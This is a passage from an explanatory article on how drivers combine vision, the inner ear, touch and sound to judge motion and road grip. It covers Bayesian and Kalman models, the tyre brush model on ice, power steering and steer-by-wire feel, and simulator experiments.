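Ignoring response time can also make people seem worse at combining the senses than they are. In *Optimal multisensory decision-making in a reaction-time task*, people could answer whenever they were ready. Judged by precision alone, they combined the senses poorly. But a model that accumulates evidence over time and across the senses, and trades accuracy against speed, explained their choices and response times. People with two sources of evidence may use the extra evidence to decide sooner, which could help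 a driver more than a slightly better estimate.

A 2025 review, *The Neural Mechanisms of Visual and Vestibular Interaction in Self-Motion Perception*, concludes that people typically behave as the theory predicts. That conclusion seems fair for heading, but the evidence for rotation is mixed, and many of these experiments had very few participants.

### Adding the prior

So far the formulas have treated every heading or height as equally likely before the senses provide any evidence. A prior allows some to be more likely than others. The simplest example is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a dark patch is ice.

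Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, takes its simplest form in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears with ice than without it. Suppose a certain dark sheen is five times more likely on an icy road than on a merely wet one, and a driver sees it in two places.

| | Ordinary road | Freezing bridge |
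|---|---|---|
| Chance of ice before looking | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Odds before | 1 to 999 | 1 to 19 |
| Odds after seeing the sheen | 5 to 999 | 5 to 19 |
| Chance of ice after looking | about 0.5% | about 21% |

The driver sees the same sheen in both places, yet ice is about forty times as likely on the bridge. A newcomer who did not know that bridges freeze early would use the prior for an ordinary road and put the chance of ice at 0.5 per cent, however carefully they looked. Better eyes or cameras would help only if they could detect some detail that distinguishes ice from water more reliably than the sheen does.

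Even on the bridge, the patch is probably just wet. The driver slows anyway because a slide may kill someone, while slowing needlessly only adds a few seconds to the trip. On the ordinary road, a driver who slowed for every such patch would be wrong about 199 times in 200 and would soon stop doing it.

Each further clue multiplies the odds again. If the car ahead twitches on the bridge, which is also five times more likely on ice, the odds rise to 25 to 19, a chance of about 57 per cent. Multiplying the odds this way works only if the clues are independent given the state of the surface. A driver who counts "dark" and "glossy" as two clues, when both describe the same reflection, will become too confident.

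Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of evidence and prior into addition. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) uses this additive form to study AI models given a picture and a text that disagree. As the title indicates, the models weigh the two much as a person might, but with systematic biases.

For a quantity such as speed or heading, a bell-shaped prior acts like one more sense, weighted by its inverse variance. In 2007, MacNeilage and colleagues used priors of this kind to explain how people interpret signals from the otoliths, which respond the same way to tilt and acceleration. Their model assumes that people expect to be upright and expect small accelerations more than large ones. These expectations suit someone on foot but can fail in an aircraft, where a pilot who cannot see the horizon may mistake acceleration for an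 upward tilt and push the nose down.

### Predicting the next moment

A driver does not start afresh at every instant. The estimate from a moment ago, together with what the driver has just done to the wheel and pedals, already predicts most of what the senses will register next. The Kalman filter, published by the engineer Rudolf Kalman in 1960, is cue combination in this running form. It needs an internal model, which for a driver is a learned sense of how the car responds to its controls. Each cycle has two steps:

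1. The internal model takes the last estimate and the latest control movements, and predicts the car's motion and the signals that should follow.
2. The filter compares the prediction with what the senses register, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference.

For a single quantity that the driver senses directly, such as the car's rate of turn, the correction is

new estimate = prediction + K × (sensed value − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

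Here P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the senses. The fraction K, called the Kalman gain, is the same weight as before, except that the prediction replaces one of the senses.

As another illustration, suppose a car takes an icy curve of 100 metres' radius at 60 km/h, which requires it to turn at roughly 10° per second. The front tyres slide, and the driver's eyes and inner ear together register only 6° per second, with a spread of 2°. A driver who confidently expected 10°, with a spread of 1°, has a gain of 0.2 and lowers the estimate only to 9.2°. A driver who also expected 10° but was already unsure of the surface, with a spread of 4°, has a gain of 0.8 and lowers it to 6.8°. If drivers work this way, someone who expects ice slows earlier and also believes the first signs of a slide sooner.

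The cycle repeats continually, and on ice the errors keep occurring in the same direction. Correcting the estimate each time is not enough, because the driver's internal model is based on normal tyre grip and is therefore wrong. The driver has to switch to a model in which the same turn of the wheel turns the car less, and someone who has never driven on ice may not have one. On a straight icy road at a steady speed, the usual model still predicts the car's motion correctly, so there is no error to notice.

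A Kalman filter can also model how a driver differs from a passenger. Both feel nearly the same motion, but the driver knows what their own hands and feet have just done and can predict the effects. Borah and colleagues applied Kalman filters to people's sense of orientation in 1988, and Bigler applied them to drivers in 2013. A good fit would show that people behave as if they ran such a filter, but not that the brain does the calculation.

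### Do two signals belong together?

Averaging two signals makes sense only if they come from the same source. *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* gives the example of someone crossing a street who hears a loud motor. The noise may come from the car in view or from another one approaching out of sight, and matching the sound to the wrong car could be fatal. A driver who hears a siren and sees a van in the mirror must likewise judge whether the siren comes from the van.

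Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, worked out how an ideal observer would solve it. Let p be the prior probability that a sight and a sound share a cause. Let L₁ be the likelihood of the two signals if they do share one, and L₂ their likelihood if they don't. Bayes' rule gives the probability c of a common cause:

c = pL₁ / (pL₁ + (1 − p)L₂)

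The observer then works out where the sound came from in two ways, once by merging it with the sight and once from hearing alone. The final estimate mixes the two answers:

estimate = c × (merged answer) + (1 − c) × (hearing-only answer)

When the signals are close together, c is high and the formula approaches ordinary cue combination. As the signals move apart, L₁ shrinks faster than L₂, and sight gradually loses influence.

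To test this, the researchers showed 19 people brief flashes and played them brief noises, each from one of five positions between 10° left and 10° right of centre. People pressed buttons to report where each had been. The model, which has only four adjustable numbers, accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in the pooled responses. A model that always merged the signals accounted for 56 per cent of the variance in how far the flashes shifted the reported positions of the sounds.

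In the fitted model, vision had a spread of about 2° and hearing about 9°. If people had always merged the two, they would have heard the noise about 95 per cent of the way towards the flash. The actual shift was much smaller because p, the prior probability of a common cause, was only 0.28. That was a sensible prior, since the flash and the noise came from the same position in just one pairing in five. With these values, the formula gives a 39 per cent chance of a common cause when both signals seem to come from straight ahead, and 8 per cent when they seem to be 20° apart.

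The model also explained an odd result from an earlier experiment. When people decided that a flash and a sound had separate causes, they tended to place the sound too far from the flash, as if the flash had repelled it. Hearing locates sounds imprecisely, and people mostly decide on separate causes in trials where the sound happens to seem far from the flash. Averaging only those trials creates the apparent repulsion.

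Seilheimer and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that the experiment had not varied the reliability of the signals, so it left part of the theory untested. Still, a 2026 review, *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, finds the same gradual change from merging to separation across many studies of sight and sound. *Perception-Inspired Bayesian Causal Fusion for Audiovisual Source Localization* (2026) applies the idea to machines, using it to decide how far a visual signal should influence the estimate of where a sound came from. The same idea also suggests an answer to Musk's question about which sensor wins when lidar and cameras disagree. The software can weigh how reliable each sensor is and how likely they are to be detecting the same object, so it doesn't have to rely on one alone.

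The prior for a common cause is probably much higher for signals about a driver's own motion, because the car's movement changes both what the eyes see and what the inner ear feels. In *Age Differences in Visual-Auditory Self-Motion Perception during a Simulated Driving Task*, Ramkhalawansingh, Keshavarz and colleagues (2016) mention a proposal that the brain always merges such signals. They contrast these signals with sounds, which come from outside the body, although the noise of the engine, tyres and wind in their simulator helped people hold a steadier speed.

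Experiments on conflicting motion signals have not produced one clear rule. In 1996, Ohmi found that vision dominated when the conflict was small and the inner ear when it was large. But in 2015, de Winkel and colleagues found that more than half of their participants merged the heading they saw with the one they felt, however far apart the two were. If a conflict lasts, people's sense of motion tends to drift towards what they see. *Environmental motion presented ahead of self-motion modulates heading direction estimation*, a 2025 study, found that seeing movement in the surroundings before setting off also altered people's judgement of heading.

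A sense can be consistent but wrong. A speedometer that always reads 5 km/h too high has almost no variance, so the weighting rule would weight it heavily and pass its error on to the combined estimate. Detecting such a bias takes experience of which instrument or sense tends to be off.

Conflicts between the eyes and the inner ear are most common in simulators, where the picture may show hard braking while the seat barely moves. On a real icy curve, signals from the two should largely match, both showing that the car is turning less than the driver expected from turning the wheel.

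### Delays and thresholds

The brain also has to combine signals that arrive at different times. In the studies of pilots mentioned earlier, the vestibular delay was generally shorter than the visual one. But Barnett-Cowan and colleagues found the reverse in 2010, when people pressed a button on noticing a stimulus. They took about 0.24 seconds to respond to a visual stimulus and 0.34 seconds to respond to a vestibular one.

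The inner ear triggers the reflex that steadies the eyes within 5 to 9 milliseconds of a head movement, but becoming aware of the movement takes far longer. Some of the extra time may pass before a gentle movement becomes strong enough to notice, so the times measured by button press may be too high. Signals from the muscles take roughly 35 to 50 milliseconds, not counting any processing in the brain. The results for the inner ear probably differ because the tasks differed, and drivers correcting for simulated wind gusts did respond sooner when they could feel the motion.

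Each sense also has a threshold, the weakest signal a person can detect. For stronger signals, the smallest noticeable change is roughly a fixed percentage of the signal, which is known as Weber's law. The percentages below come from laboratory experiments.

| What changes | Smallest noticeable change |
|---|---|
| Acceleration, felt | 2–5% |
| Rate of turn, felt | 3–13% |
| Rate of turn, seen | 7–11% |
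| Angle of the steering wheel | about 10% |
| Force on the steering wheel | about 10% |
| Curve of the path ahead, seen | about 11% |
| Forward speed, seen, within half a second | about 50% |

People see very well where they are going but are slow to see that their speed has changed, whereas the body can feel small differences in acceleration. The smallest signals people can detect through the steering wheel are a turn of about a third of a degree and a force of about 0.45 newtons, the weight of a 46-gram object. The force figure is an extrapolation from measurements with stronger forces.

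Drivers on the road are probably less sensitive than these values suggest. In a typical experiment, people sat in the dark, felt one kind of movement and had nothing to do except notice it. A driver is steering, watching traffic and feeling several movements at once. Experimenters have added these burdens separately, and most of them raise the threshold:

- Controlling the motion, instead of just sitting through it, raised thresholds by a factor of about 1.6.
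- A second task that demanded attention also raised them.
- A visual scene that suggested acceleration made people five to six times less sensitive to being tilted.

The effect varies between people. In a 2014 simulator study by Pretto and colleagues, active driving raised some participants' thresholds up to fourfold and left others' unchanged. Those whose thresholds stayed the same reported feeling more immersed in the simulation.

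Across such studies, the increase ranges from about 1.5 to 6 times. If the same held for the steering wheel, the smallest turn a busy driver could feel would be between half a degree and two degrees. Delays also grow when several signals arrive together, and one study found them longer in real flight than in a simulator. On an icy road, a driver who is watching the traffic could therefore miss a faint change in the steering that people can detect in a laboratory.

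## How grip reaches the driver's hands, body and ears

Any change a driver feels in the steering on ice begins where the front tyres touch the road, in two patches of rubber each about the size of a hand. A tyre that points away from its direction of travel pushes the car sideways, and the same push twists the wheel back towards straight ahead. The driver's hands work against this twist, called the self-aligning torque, in every bend. The torque begins to fade before the tyre runs out of grip, so the steering can go light while the tyre can still produce more side force. How useful that warning is depends on the car's steering and the surface.

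### A row of bristles

Engineers often explain how a tyre behaves with the brush model, which treats the tread as a row of independent, springy bristles running from the front to the back of the contact patch. *GM3* (2025) uses this model because it captures how the force levels off near the friction limit with little computation.

When the driver turns the steering wheel, the tyre points a few degrees away from the direction in which it is moving. This difference is the slip angle. The tip of each bristle sticks to the road at the front of the patch, while the wheel carries its root sideways. The bristle bends further the longer it stays in contact, so it pushes hardest towards the back. The combined side force therefore acts behind the centre of the patch, at first by a sixth of the patch's length. This distance, called the pneumatic trail, is the lever arm through which the side force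 twists the wheel.

Friction limits how far a bristle can bend. A bristle slides once its push exceeds μ times its load. The model assumes that the load follows a parabola along the patch, greatest in the middle and zero at both ends. The bristles at the back bend the most and carry little load, so they slide first. As the slip angle grows, the sliding zone spreads forward until it fills the patch.

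Let x be the slip as a share of the slip at full sliding, F_z the load on the tyre, and a half the length of the patch. With a parabolic load, x is also the share of the patch that is sliding. The sticking bristles supply a side force of 3μF_z·x(1 − x)², and the sliding ones supply μF_z·x²(3 − 2x). Added together, they give:

side force = μF_z[1 − (1 − x)³]

Multiplying this by the pneumatic trail, which shrinks as the sliding spreads, gives:

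torque = μF_z·a·x(1 − x)³

*Estimation and Decomposition of Rack Force for Driving on Uneven Roads* (Bhardwaj, Slavin and colleagues, 2020) gives separate formulas for the side force and the trail, whose product is this torque. The researchers also compared the model with measurements from a Lincoln with strain gauges on the rods that steer its front wheels. In a slalom, the brush model's average error was 7.9 per cent of the range of measured forces, compared with 10.1 per cent for a simpler model in which side force grows in proportion to slip. They drove at 15 to 30 km/h and assumed a friction coefficient of 1, so the result supports the model on a road with good grip but does not test it on ice.

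### Why the steering goes light

The torque peaks where the slope of x(1 − x)³, which is (1 − x)²(1 − 4x), first reaches zero. This happens at x = 1/4, when a quarter of the patch is sliding. The side force is then 1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64 of its limit, or 58 per cent. If the driver turns the wheel further, the tyre pushes the car sideways harder but resists the driver's hands less. At full sliding, the side force acts through the centre of the patch and the torque disappears.

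Hsu (2009), in *Estimation and Control of Lateral Tire Forces Using Steering Torque*, writes that skilled drivers use this drop in torque to tell that the limit is near. But most cars also have a second lever arm, built into the steering. The axis about which a front wheel turns usually leans, so that it meets the road slightly ahead of the contact patch. The wheel then trails behind its axis like the castor on a shopping trolley, which helps it to straighten. This arm, the mechanical trail, does not shrink when the tyre slides. If its length is t, the total becomes:

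torque = μF_z{a·x(1 − x)³ + t[1 − (1 − x)³]}

The torque now peaks at x = 1/4 + 3t/(4a). For a patch 12 cm long (a = 6 cm) and an arm of t = 2 cm, the peak is at x = 1/2, where the side force has reached 88 per cent of its limit. The torque then falls by only 6 per cent before the tyre slides completely. With an arm of 6 cm, the torque would not fall before that point.

In laboratory tests, people notice a change in steering force of about 10 per cent, so they would probably miss a fall of 6 per cent. They might still notice that the steering had stopped getting heavier as they turned the wheel. The fall may also be larger than the model predicts. Hsu reports that the brush model's formula for the pneumatic trail is less accurate in practice than its formula for side force, and mostly uses a trail that shrinks linearly from its starting length to zero. With that trail and the same 2 cm arm,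 the torque still peaks late, at about 91 per cent of the limit, but then falls by about a quarter, which a driver could well feel.

*Rubber friction and tire dynamics* (2010) calculates that the self-aligning torque depends strongly on the shape of the contact patch and can even reverse at large slip angles. A driver who has learned how one car's steering behaves near the limit of grip may therefore misjudge another's.

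### What ice does to the signal

At small slip angles, side force grows in proportion to the angle. The force gained per degree is the tyre's cornering stiffness, C, which depends mainly on the tyre and very little on friction. The tyre begins to slide completely at a slip angle of 3μF_z/C, where μ is the friction coefficient and F_z is the vertical load on the tyre. When μ falls from 0.8 to 0.1, full sliding begins at an eighth of the angle, and every force and torque at the limit is an eighth as large.

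The figures below are for one tyre carrying 4,000 newtons, with a cornering stiffness of 1,000 newtons per degree and the same contact patch and 2 cm arm as before. The last row assumes the slip angle grows by 5° per second.

| | Dry asphalt (μ = 0.8) | Ice (μ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest side force | 3,200 N | 400 N |
| Largest torque | 68 N·m | 8.5 N·m |
| Slip angle at largest torque | 4.8° | 0.6° |
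| Slip angle at full sliding | 9.6° | 1.2° |
| Time from largest torque to full sliding | 0.96 s | 0.12 s |

On dry asphalt, the driver has almost a second to feel the change and stop turning the wheel. On ice, the driver has 0.12 seconds, which is hardly enough for signals from the arms to reach the brain and for the hands to respond, so the car starts to slide almost as soon as the driver feels the warning.

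An attentive driver might do better by noticing the weight of the steering earlier, well before the peak. Suppose a gentle bend with a radius of about 570 metres, taken at 60 km/h, requires 200 newtons from the tyre. That is a sixteenth of the tyre's limit on dry asphalt but half of its limit on ice. Under the brush model, the pneumatic trail is 1.9 cm on the asphalt and 1.2 cm on the ice, and the total torque falls from 7.8 to 6.5 N·m. The steering is therefore 17 per cent lighter on the ice at the same speed in the same bend. In a laboratory, people could feel such a difference between two steering wheels tried one after the other, but a driver has to compare the steering with a memory of how it usually feels in a bend like this one.

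### Using grip to sense it

On a straight road at a steady speed, the front tyres need almost no side force and x is close to zero. μ then drops out of both formulas. Side force becomes C times the slip angle, and the brush model's torque becomes a/3 times that force. Dry asphalt and ice give the same small forces for the same small slip angle, so the steering feels the same on both. The curves separate only when the tyre uses a fair share of the available grip.

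Computers have the same limitation. In Hsu's experiments, software that estimated friction from side force alone succeeded only once the tyres were using 80 per cent of their maximum side force, while software that used steering torque needed 50 per cent. Torque is more informative because the pneumatic trail starts to shrink as soon as any part of the contact patch slides, while the total force still looks normal.

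A driver therefore has to use some of the grip to learn about it, usually by braking lightly. This mostly gives a lower bound. If the car slows normally at one metre per second squared, the driver knows that μ is at least about 0.1, which rules out only the slipperiest ice. Telling wet asphalt from most ice would take braking at about three metres per second squared, which needs a firm push on the pedal and is unwise with a lorry close behind. If the antilock brakes start to pulse during a gentle test, the driver knows that the limit of grip is low and that the car has reached it.

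Testing in a bend is riskier because braking and turning share the same grip. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026), which uses the brush model's side-force formula to control self-driving cars, gives the side force that remains during braking:

largest side force = √((μF_z)² − F_x²)

Here F_x is the braking force. On the ice in the table, where the limit is 400 newtons, a tyre braking with 240 newtons can still supply 320 newtons sideways. At 390 newtons of braking, it can supply only 89 newtons sideways, which is too little for the gentle bend.

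The driver can also test grip with a small movement of the steering wheel, which makes use of the shrinking trail. But this reveals little about the rear tyres, because in most cars the rear wheels do not steer and send no torque to the driver's hands. If the rear tyres slide first, the driver feels through the seat and the inner ear that the car is rotating more than expected. These senses respond to the car's acceleration and rotation, which depend on the total force from the tyres and not on where it acts in the contact patch, so they provide no equivalent of the early drop in steering torque.

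### Vibration and sound

Vibration reaches the driver even when the car is going straight. Its frequency is the car's speed divided by the spacing of the bumps. At 80 km/h, the driver feels ripples half a metre apart as a vibration of about 44 hertz and hears stones 2 cm apart as a sound of about 1,100 hertz.

Böhle, Schick and Müller (2025), in *Steering Feedback in Dynamic Driving Simulators*, place the transition from touch to hearing between 30 and 100 hertz. They note that the standard measures of steering feel stop at 30 hertz and that engineers mostly treat faster vibrations as a comfort issue. They had 42 people drive a car on a country road and then repeat the drive four times in a simulator, wearing noise-cancelling headphones. The simulator used one of two tyre models, with or without added vibration from the engine and wheels. Among the 33 people with usable results, the added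 vibration strongly affected their ratings of road feel, while the tyre model mattered much less. Some of what drivers perceive as road feel may therefore come from the car itself.

Gravel is easy to recognise by sound, because stones rattle against each other and strike the underside of the car. On a wet road, the tread squeezes water out of the contact patch and throws it up as spray, which makes a hiss. Drivers can also see the spray behind other vehicles, so it is one of the few signs of the road's condition visible from a distance. If the road still looks wet but the hiss and spray have stopped, the water may have frozen.

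Snow and ice can both make tyres quieter. Fresh snow cushions the tread, and its air gaps absorb sound. A fairly thick layer of ice can fill the hollows between the stones in the asphalt, so the tread rolls over a smoother surface. But a dangerous film can be only 30 micrometres thick, far less than the depth of the hollows in most asphalt, and may hardly change the sound. Unusually quiet tyres are therefore a reason to suspect ice, but ordinary tyre noise does not rule it out. Drivers can hear the texture of the road and the water on it, but can judge friction only indirectly from the sound.

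### How gravel differs from ice

A car slides on ice when its tires slip over the firm surface, often on a thin film of water. On deep, loose gravel, it can slide even when the tires grip the top stones, because those stones roll and shift over the ones beneath. Grip then depends on how well the stones lock together, which varies with their shape, size and how tightly traffic has packed them.

The ploughing that helps a locked wheel stop on deep gravel probably also slows a car sliding sideways, because the tyres push up a ridge of stones beside them. According to Hsu, the side force on dry asphalt reaches a distinct peak and then drops slightly, whereas experiments on dry gravel found that it levels off. A car that starts to slide on gravel therefore keeps most of its side force, and an experienced driver can often control the slide.

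A thin scatter of stones on hard asphalt is more treacherous because there are too few to build up a ridge, and they can roll between the tyre and the road like ball bearings. A driver who enters a bend at a speed suited to clean asphalt may lose much of the grip within a metre or two.

On gravel with μ at 0.35, the steering torque at the limit of grip is three and a half times as large as on ice with μ at 0.1, but the constant shaking can mask small changes in it. Smooth ice causes little shaking, but there is also very little torque for the driver to feel.

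### What power steering filters out

Electric power steering uses a motor to do part of the driver's work. It has to reduce the forces coming from the tyres. *Rack Force Estimation for Driving on Uneven Road Surfaces* (Bhardwaj et al., 2020) explains that the system leaves some of these forces in place to keep the driver aware of the road, and warns against removing them completely.

Some of the forces in the steering have nothing to do with grip. Unbalanced wheels and uneven brakes make the steering wheel shake, and friction in the mechanism can hide small changes in force. The car's weight also produces a torque, called jacking torque, because the steering axis leans and turning the wheels slightly raises or lowers the front of the car. Filtering out the shaking would make the tyres' signal clearer, but a filter that smooths all fast vibration also removes the feel of the road's texture.

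In the gentle bend on ice, the steering was 1.35 N·m lighter for each front tyre. If the steering wheel turns fifteen times as far as the road wheels and has a radius of 19 cm, the driver's hands feel a difference of just under one newton. If the power steering motor supplies two thirds of the effort, that difference falls to about 0.3 newtons, below the roughly 0.45 newtons that people can detect at a steering wheel. Real systems vary the motor's share with speed and effort, so these numbers are only a guide, but they suggest that ordinary power steering can make the early sign of ice too faint to feel.

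Software can also adjust each component of the steering force separately. Bhardwaj and colleagues mention that engineers could tune these components to offer "luxurious" or "sporty" driving. The same icy road could then feel different in the same car, depending on the setting.

### Steering without a mechanical link

Steer-by-wire removes the shaft between the steering wheel and the front wheels. Sensors measure how far the driver turns the wheel, one motor steers the car, and another pushes back against the driver's hands. The driver feels forces from the tyres through the steering wheel only if the designers program the second motor to reproduce them.

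Autorevue's *Steer-by-Wire* (2026) reports that customers can now order the Mercedes EQS with no mechanical link, for 3,000 euros extra in Austria. The steering wheel turns only 170 degrees from end to end, so drivers never need to change their grip. If the whole system fails, the car can still steer to some extent by turning its rear wheels and braking individual wheels. Rodriguez (2026), in *Steer-by-wire*, expects Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Fiat, to bring the technology to larger numbers of cars in 2027. Auto Bild's *Gaga oder genial?* describes a drive around an indoor kart track with the system planned for the next Peugeot 208. SRF's *«Steer-by-Wire»* compares driving such a car to holding a game controller.

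*High Speed Emulation in a Vehicle-in-the-Loop Driving Simulator* (2022) sets out one recipe for artificial feel, which its designers based on earlier work on steer-by-wire cars:

torque at the steering wheel = damping + inertia + W × (aligning torque + jacking torque)

Damping and inertia imitate the drag and weight of a conventional steering column, and the weighting W imitates power steering. The aligning torque comes from a tyre model like the one above, which needs a value for μ. If the software assumed dry asphalt, the steering would keep its normal weight on ice, and the driver would lose a warning that a mechanical link provides, even if only faintly.

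The EQS avoids at least part of this problem. Mercedes-Benz says the system uses the restoring forces on the steered wheels to calculate the contact between tyre and road, so lower forces on ice can affect the result. The company also says the system can eliminate unwanted vibration from uneven roads. A driver may then have to rely more on the seat and the sound of the tyres to notice a change of surface.

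Steer-by-wire could also strengthen the warning. The software could reproduce only the torque from the pneumatic trail at the steering wheel, leaving out the torque from the mechanical trail. In the brush model, the torque would then peak at 58 per cent of the available side force instead of 88 per cent. The software would first have to separate the pneumatic trail's torque from everything else in the steering, which is hardest when the forces are as small as they are on ice.

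## Simulator experiments that remove or alter a sense

In a driving simulator, experimenters can control what each of the driver's senses receives. They can hold the platform still while the picture keeps moving, mute the engine, or remove the resistance from the steering wheel, and have people repeat the same drive with and without the signal. If people drive worse without it, they were probably using it. Experimenters can also weaken a signal or make it false, for example by simulating the grip of ice while showing dry asphalt, which would be irresponsible on a public road.

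If drivers weight their senses by reliability, losing one should do the most harm when the others are poor.

### Feeling the car move

A gust of wind is a good test of motion feedback because the driver cannot see it coming. In 1983, Wierwille, Casali and Repa measured how quickly drivers steered against sudden simulated crosswinds. The drivers took an average of 0.56 seconds when the simulator stood still and 0.44 seconds when it moved. At 80 km/h, a car covers 2.7 metres in the 0.12-second difference.

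An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *The Effect of Simulator Motion on Driver Performance* (Repa, Leucht and Wierwille, 1982), divided 24 drivers among four conditions, from no motion to rolling, turning and weakened sideways movement combined. Drivers who felt motion moved the steering wheel less and kept closer to their path. The results also suggested that motion matters more as manoeuvres become more extreme.

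Gusts and bends usually disturb a car together, so it is hard to tell which of them feeling the car's motion helps a driver handle. Wolters, van der El and colleagues (2018) separated the two in *Effects of Simulator Motion on Driver Steering Performance with Various Visual Degradations*. Twelve people steered a car at a fixed 50 km/h along a winding road while gusts pushed it sideways. The researchers built the bends and the gusts from sine waves of different frequencies, so the frequency of each deviation showed which had caused it. People could see 100 metres of road ahead in half of the conditions and only 5 metres, or 0.36 seconds of travel, in the other half. The shorter view did not reach even the nearer of the two points that Land and Horwood's drivers needed.

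Motion helped drivers correct for gusts in every condition, and it helped more when they could see only 5 metres ahead than when they could see 100. With 100 metres of view, motion made no difference to how well they followed the bends, but with 5 metres it kept them closer to the middle of the road. This agrees with Donges's division of steering into preview and feedback. Drivers who see a bend coming can steer for it without feeling the motion, but they cannot see a gust coming, so they have to rely on feedback.

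Wolters and colleagues may still have had too little chance of finding an effect of motion in the bends. The platform reproduced only about an eighth of the car's sideways acceleration, so they were comparing weak motion with none. Gust strength also matters. In 2012, Damveld and colleagues used gusts less than a third as strong and found no significant effect of motion, possibly because some of the movements were too faint to feel.

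### Slaloms with the motion turned down

In a slalom, a car swings from side to side at a steady speed, and a simulator's platform can copy those swings at a chosen scale, from 0 (no motion) to 1 (the car's full motion). Several research groups have found that drivers make more steering corrections when the platform stands still, and most found that drivers also follow the course less accurately. After repeated runs, drivers make fewer corrections and drive better.

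Markkula, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling visual-vestibular integration and behavioural adaptation in the driving simulator*, built a mathematical model of a driver to explain this pattern. The model estimates how fast the car is turning by combining vision and the inner ear:

perceived rate of turn = W₁ω + W₂αω

Here ω is the simulated car's true rate of turn, α is the scale of the motion, and W₁ and W₂ are the weights of vision and the inner ear. Each sense also has some random error. The model compares the perceived rate with the rate that would bring the car back to its line within 1.8 seconds, and steers in proportion to the difference.

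The researchers assumed that drivers have learned on real roads to give equal weight to the rotation they see and the rotation they feel. Suppose the simulated car turns at 5° per second, about the peak in their slalom, and the simulator scales physical motion by 0.4, so the driver feels only 2° per second. The perceived rate is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5° per second. The modelled driver underestimates the turn, steers too far and then has to correct, much as people do on their first runs.

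It can then adapt by checking each sense against the rate of turn that its own steering should produce. Vision's only error is random, with a variance of 0.25. The inner ear has the same random error but also misses 60 per cent of every turn. If the rate swings smoothly between 5° per second to the left and 5° per second to the right, its square averages 12.5, and the inner ear's mean squared error is 0.6² × 12.5 + 0.25 = 4.75. Weighting both senses by the inverse of their mean squared errors gives the inner ear a weight of 5 per cent and raises the perceived rate to 97 per cent of the true one. A driver could use the same kind of check to find that a sense is consistent but wrong.

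The model also improved when it steered more often or by larger amounts, and the experiments do not show which of these changes people make. They are evidence against the idea that drivers learn to scale the weak motion back up to full size. If the model does this, the motion scale barely affects its accuracy, but in several experiments people drove the slalom best at scales between 0.4 and 0.8, where 1 is full motion.

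Markkula and colleagues' model reproduced this odd optimum, although they had not set out to explain it. With full motion, the model reaches the outermost point of each swing slightly late. When it underestimates its rate of turn a little, it starts the next swing earlier, and the two errors cancel. Berthoz and colleagues found the same change of timing in human drivers in 2013. The agreement is encouraging, but the model's results are all simulations. Drivers may also do worse at full scale because the platform's errors become more noticeable, or because it is hard to steer precisely while the seat throws them from side to side.

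Part of the optimum could come from the scoring method. Romano, Markkula and colleagues (2019), in *An objective assessment of the utility of a driving simulator*, point out that researchers often measure accuracy as the distance from a line they have drawn themselves. A driver who takes a gentler line to reduce the sideways push may avoid every cone and still score badly.

In several simulator studies, drivers took bends faster or more tightly when they could not feel the sideways push. The push seems to restrain speed, which gives some support to Dreyfus's idea that a driver feels a dangerous speed through the seat. The support is limited because the push is no stronger on a wet road, where the same speed is more dangerous.

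### Engine sound and speed

On a straight road at a constant speed, a driver without a speedometer has to judge speed mainly by eye and ear. Early experiments disagreed about how much hearing contributes. Evans in 1970, Matthews and Cousins in 1980, and Denjean and colleagues in 2012 concluded that a lack of sound makes people underestimate their speed. McLane and Wierwille in 1975 and Horswill and McKenna in 1999 found no significant difference.

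In *Multisensory Processing in Simulated Driving*, Pandi (2018) analysed the driving of 133 people, most of them about 20 years old. Of these, 68 drove on a sunny road and 65 on a dark one in heavy rain. They had to hold 80 km/h without a speedometer and stay in the middle of a straight lane, slowing for a speed bump about once a minute. Each person drove for four minutes with the picture alone, four with engine sound added, four with motion added and four with both. The table gives their average speed between the bumps, with its standard deviation in brackets.

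| Signals available | Sunny road, km/h | Stormy road, km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Vision only | 103.1 (6.2) | 113.2 (6.2) |
| Vision and motion | 102.4 (6.5) | 111.7 (6.5) |
| Vision and sound | 91.0 (4.8) | 94.1 (4.2) |
| Vision, motion and sound | 90.7 (4.7) | 96.6 (4.3) |

Everyone drove too fast. Sound alone lowered the average speed by 12 km/h in sunshine and 19 km/h in the storm, and made it steadier. Motion neither lowered the speed nor steadied it, even though the platform vibrated more strongly as the car went faster.

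People drove faster in the storm even though they were all trying to hold the same speed. The rain and darkness hid much of the passing scenery, so they probably felt they were going slower than they were. A driver in a real car can correct that impression by looking at the speedometer.

Motion was more useful for staying in the lane. In sunshine, it reduced the car's wandering by about a tenth. In the storm, motion or sound alone reduced it by about a sixth, and both together by almost a quarter. The engine sound contained no information about the car's position in the lane, but Pandi suggests that it helped indirectly by making the speed steadier. Older drivers may respond differently, since Ramkhalawansingh and colleagues found in 2017 that motion helped them maintain their speed but made their lane-keeping worse.

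In the storm, sound helped drivers more with speed and motion helped them more with lane-keeping, as cue combination predicts, though different people drove in the two kinds of weather. The design also favoured sound. The engine's pitch rose in exact proportion to its revolutions, and people heard it during a practice drive with a working speedometer, so they could learn what 80 km/h sounded like. Wind and tyre noise in a real car are less precise guides to speed. The instructions also fixed the speed, so the results show how well people judge it, but not how fast they would choose to drive in a quiet car.

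### Force at the steering wheel

Toffin, Reymond and colleagues (2007), in *Role of steering wheel feedback on driver performance*, describe two ways steering force could help drivers in a bend. The force carries information about the car's sideways acceleration, which drivers might need to tune their internal model of the car. It also pushes against their hands, which might make the wheel easier to hold steady.

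Switching off the steering wheel's resistance removes both the help it gives drivers in controlling the wheel and any information it gives them about the road. Experiments by Toffin and colleagues in 2003 and Mohellebi and colleagues in 2009 indicated that people keep to their lane less well without it, possibly so badly that some give up. These results are good evidence that a wheel without resistance is hard to control, but not that drivers normally learn about the road from the resistance.

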